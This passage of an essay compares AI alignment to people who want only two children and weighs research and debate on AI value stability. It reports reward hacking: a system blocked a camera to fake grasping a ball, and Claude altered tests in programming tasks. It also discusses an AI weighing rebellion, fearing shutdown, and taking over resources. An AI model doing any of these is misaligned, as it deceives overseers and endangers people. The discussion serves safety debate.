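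When the researchers intervened without retraining, a model's stability depended largely on its preference after the first stage. When they changed the weights, stability depended on whether later stages had altered that first preference. Two models can therefore give the same answers today but respond very differently to pressure, and a developer who checked only their final answers would miss the difference. Similarly, two people who both plan to have two children may differ in how easily a new partner would change their minds.

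Reflection is harder to study. The closest test is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), in which language models repeatedly revised themselves and wrote down values of their own. Three values met the study's standard for being universal, even though the number of rounds varied greatly between runs. Other values depended on the model. Acknowledging uncertainty appeared in six to nine runs for each of the Claude models and GPT-5.1, but in only one run each for GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini. Claude Sonnet never named safety as a value in its nine runs, although the Claude models did treat it as an operating rule.

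The shared values persisted over many rounds, whereas we might expect them to disappear if reflection reliably made trained minds discard what training had favoured. But their persistence is weak evidence that the models had examined them. GPT-4o may just have been repeating itself, since it kept using the same words for its values through more than 100 rounds and a blind judge could not tell its successive changes apart. According to the study, a model with stable stated values also may not act on them.

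### What wanting two children would mean for an AI

A man could father fifty children by donating sperm, but most people who want children want only two or three. An AI could differ from its training target in a similar way, by caring about what its developers wanted but also about other things. The table compares this case with some others.

| A person who | An AI that |
|---|---|
| Tries to have as many genetic children as possible | Tries to maximize exactly what training rewarded |
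| Wants two children along with friends, comfort and a career | Cares about people's welfare along with many other things |
| Would happily raise children who carry none of their DNA | Pursues something that resembles human welfare but leaves out what people value in it |
| Wants no children | Does not care about people at all |

An AI that pursues its training target as closely as a prolific sperm donor pursues evolution's is not necessarily the safest, because developers may have rewarded the wrong thing. In one early experiment, people rewarded a system controlling a simulated robot hand when the hand appeared to be holding a ball. The system learned to earn the reward without grasping the ball, by placing the hand between the ball and the camera.

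*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* finds grounds for hope in people who have two children. Contraception was a completely new option, yet most people still want children, and usually their own rather than a genetically superior sperm donor's. If evolution's target survived that well in such different conditions, a model's trained tendency to follow instructions might survive too.

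The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, draws two opposite lessons from the same facts. The post lists seven aims that helped our ancestors reproduce and scores how strongly people still pursue each, from 0 to 10. Status gets 10, parenting 7, and having friends and family 6, and the average is 8.2. The scores are openly made up, but they illustrate that people still pursue most of these aims energetically, even though doing so no longer brings them close to maximum fitness. By that measure, ignoring sperm donation is an enormous failure. But people also freeze their eggs and go through difficult fertility treatment to have children, when the invention of birth control might have put an end to births.

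A reader of the post added that people accept substitutes for some things and not others. Many are happy to have the pleasure of sex without a child, but would be disturbed by a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child. If an AI cared about people the way parents care about children, it might likewise refuse to replace them with something that only produced the same signals.

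Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that people's desires will drift further from genetic fitness as technology offers more ways to satisfy them. Similarly, they say an AI that had learned something like friendliness would eventually invent its own equivalent of birth control, satisfying that desire in ways people would find pointless. An AI that cared about people a little might keep a few of them on a small reserve and use nearly everything else for its own purposes, but they think even this is more than we should expect.

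The two sides are partly judging different things. Two children out of a possible fifty is a low score, 4%, for anyone who wants the target maximized, but it may be a complete success for a parent who wanted a family. The stakes also differ between fertility and AI, because nobody suffers when a couple doesn't have the other 48 children, but people could lose almost everything to an AI that gave them 4% of its attention and resources.

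Wanting only a limited amount of something could itself make an AI safer. For many parents, a third child would add less than the second did, and MacAskill suggests that an AI might value resources in the same way. Suppose its satisfaction is the square root of what it has. A guaranteed salary of 100 gives it a satisfaction of 10. A rebellion with an even chance of winning 200 or nothing gives it an average of about 7.1 (½ × √200), so it would prefer the salary. It would prefer to rebel only if the prize exceeded 400.

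This works only if the salary is secure. An AI that expected people to shut it down, or a later AI to replace it, might decide that cooperating was riskier than not cooperating. People would also have to convince it that they would keep the bargain.

The optimistic essay proposes another way partial concern might be enough. Developers would start with an AI they could trust only on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. They would ask it to build a successor they could trust on 24-month tasks, and that successor would build a better one. No system would have to oversee one much more capable than itself, and the early systems would never have the kind of power that would test their other desires.

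A commenter objected that the plan's first step assumes the problem is already solved. Claude still cheated on programming tasks that took an hour, and developers caught it partly because a computer can check whether a program has altered its own tests. No such check exists for a year of research into whether another AI is trustworthy. The people grading that research could be fooled, as the people watching the robot hand were.
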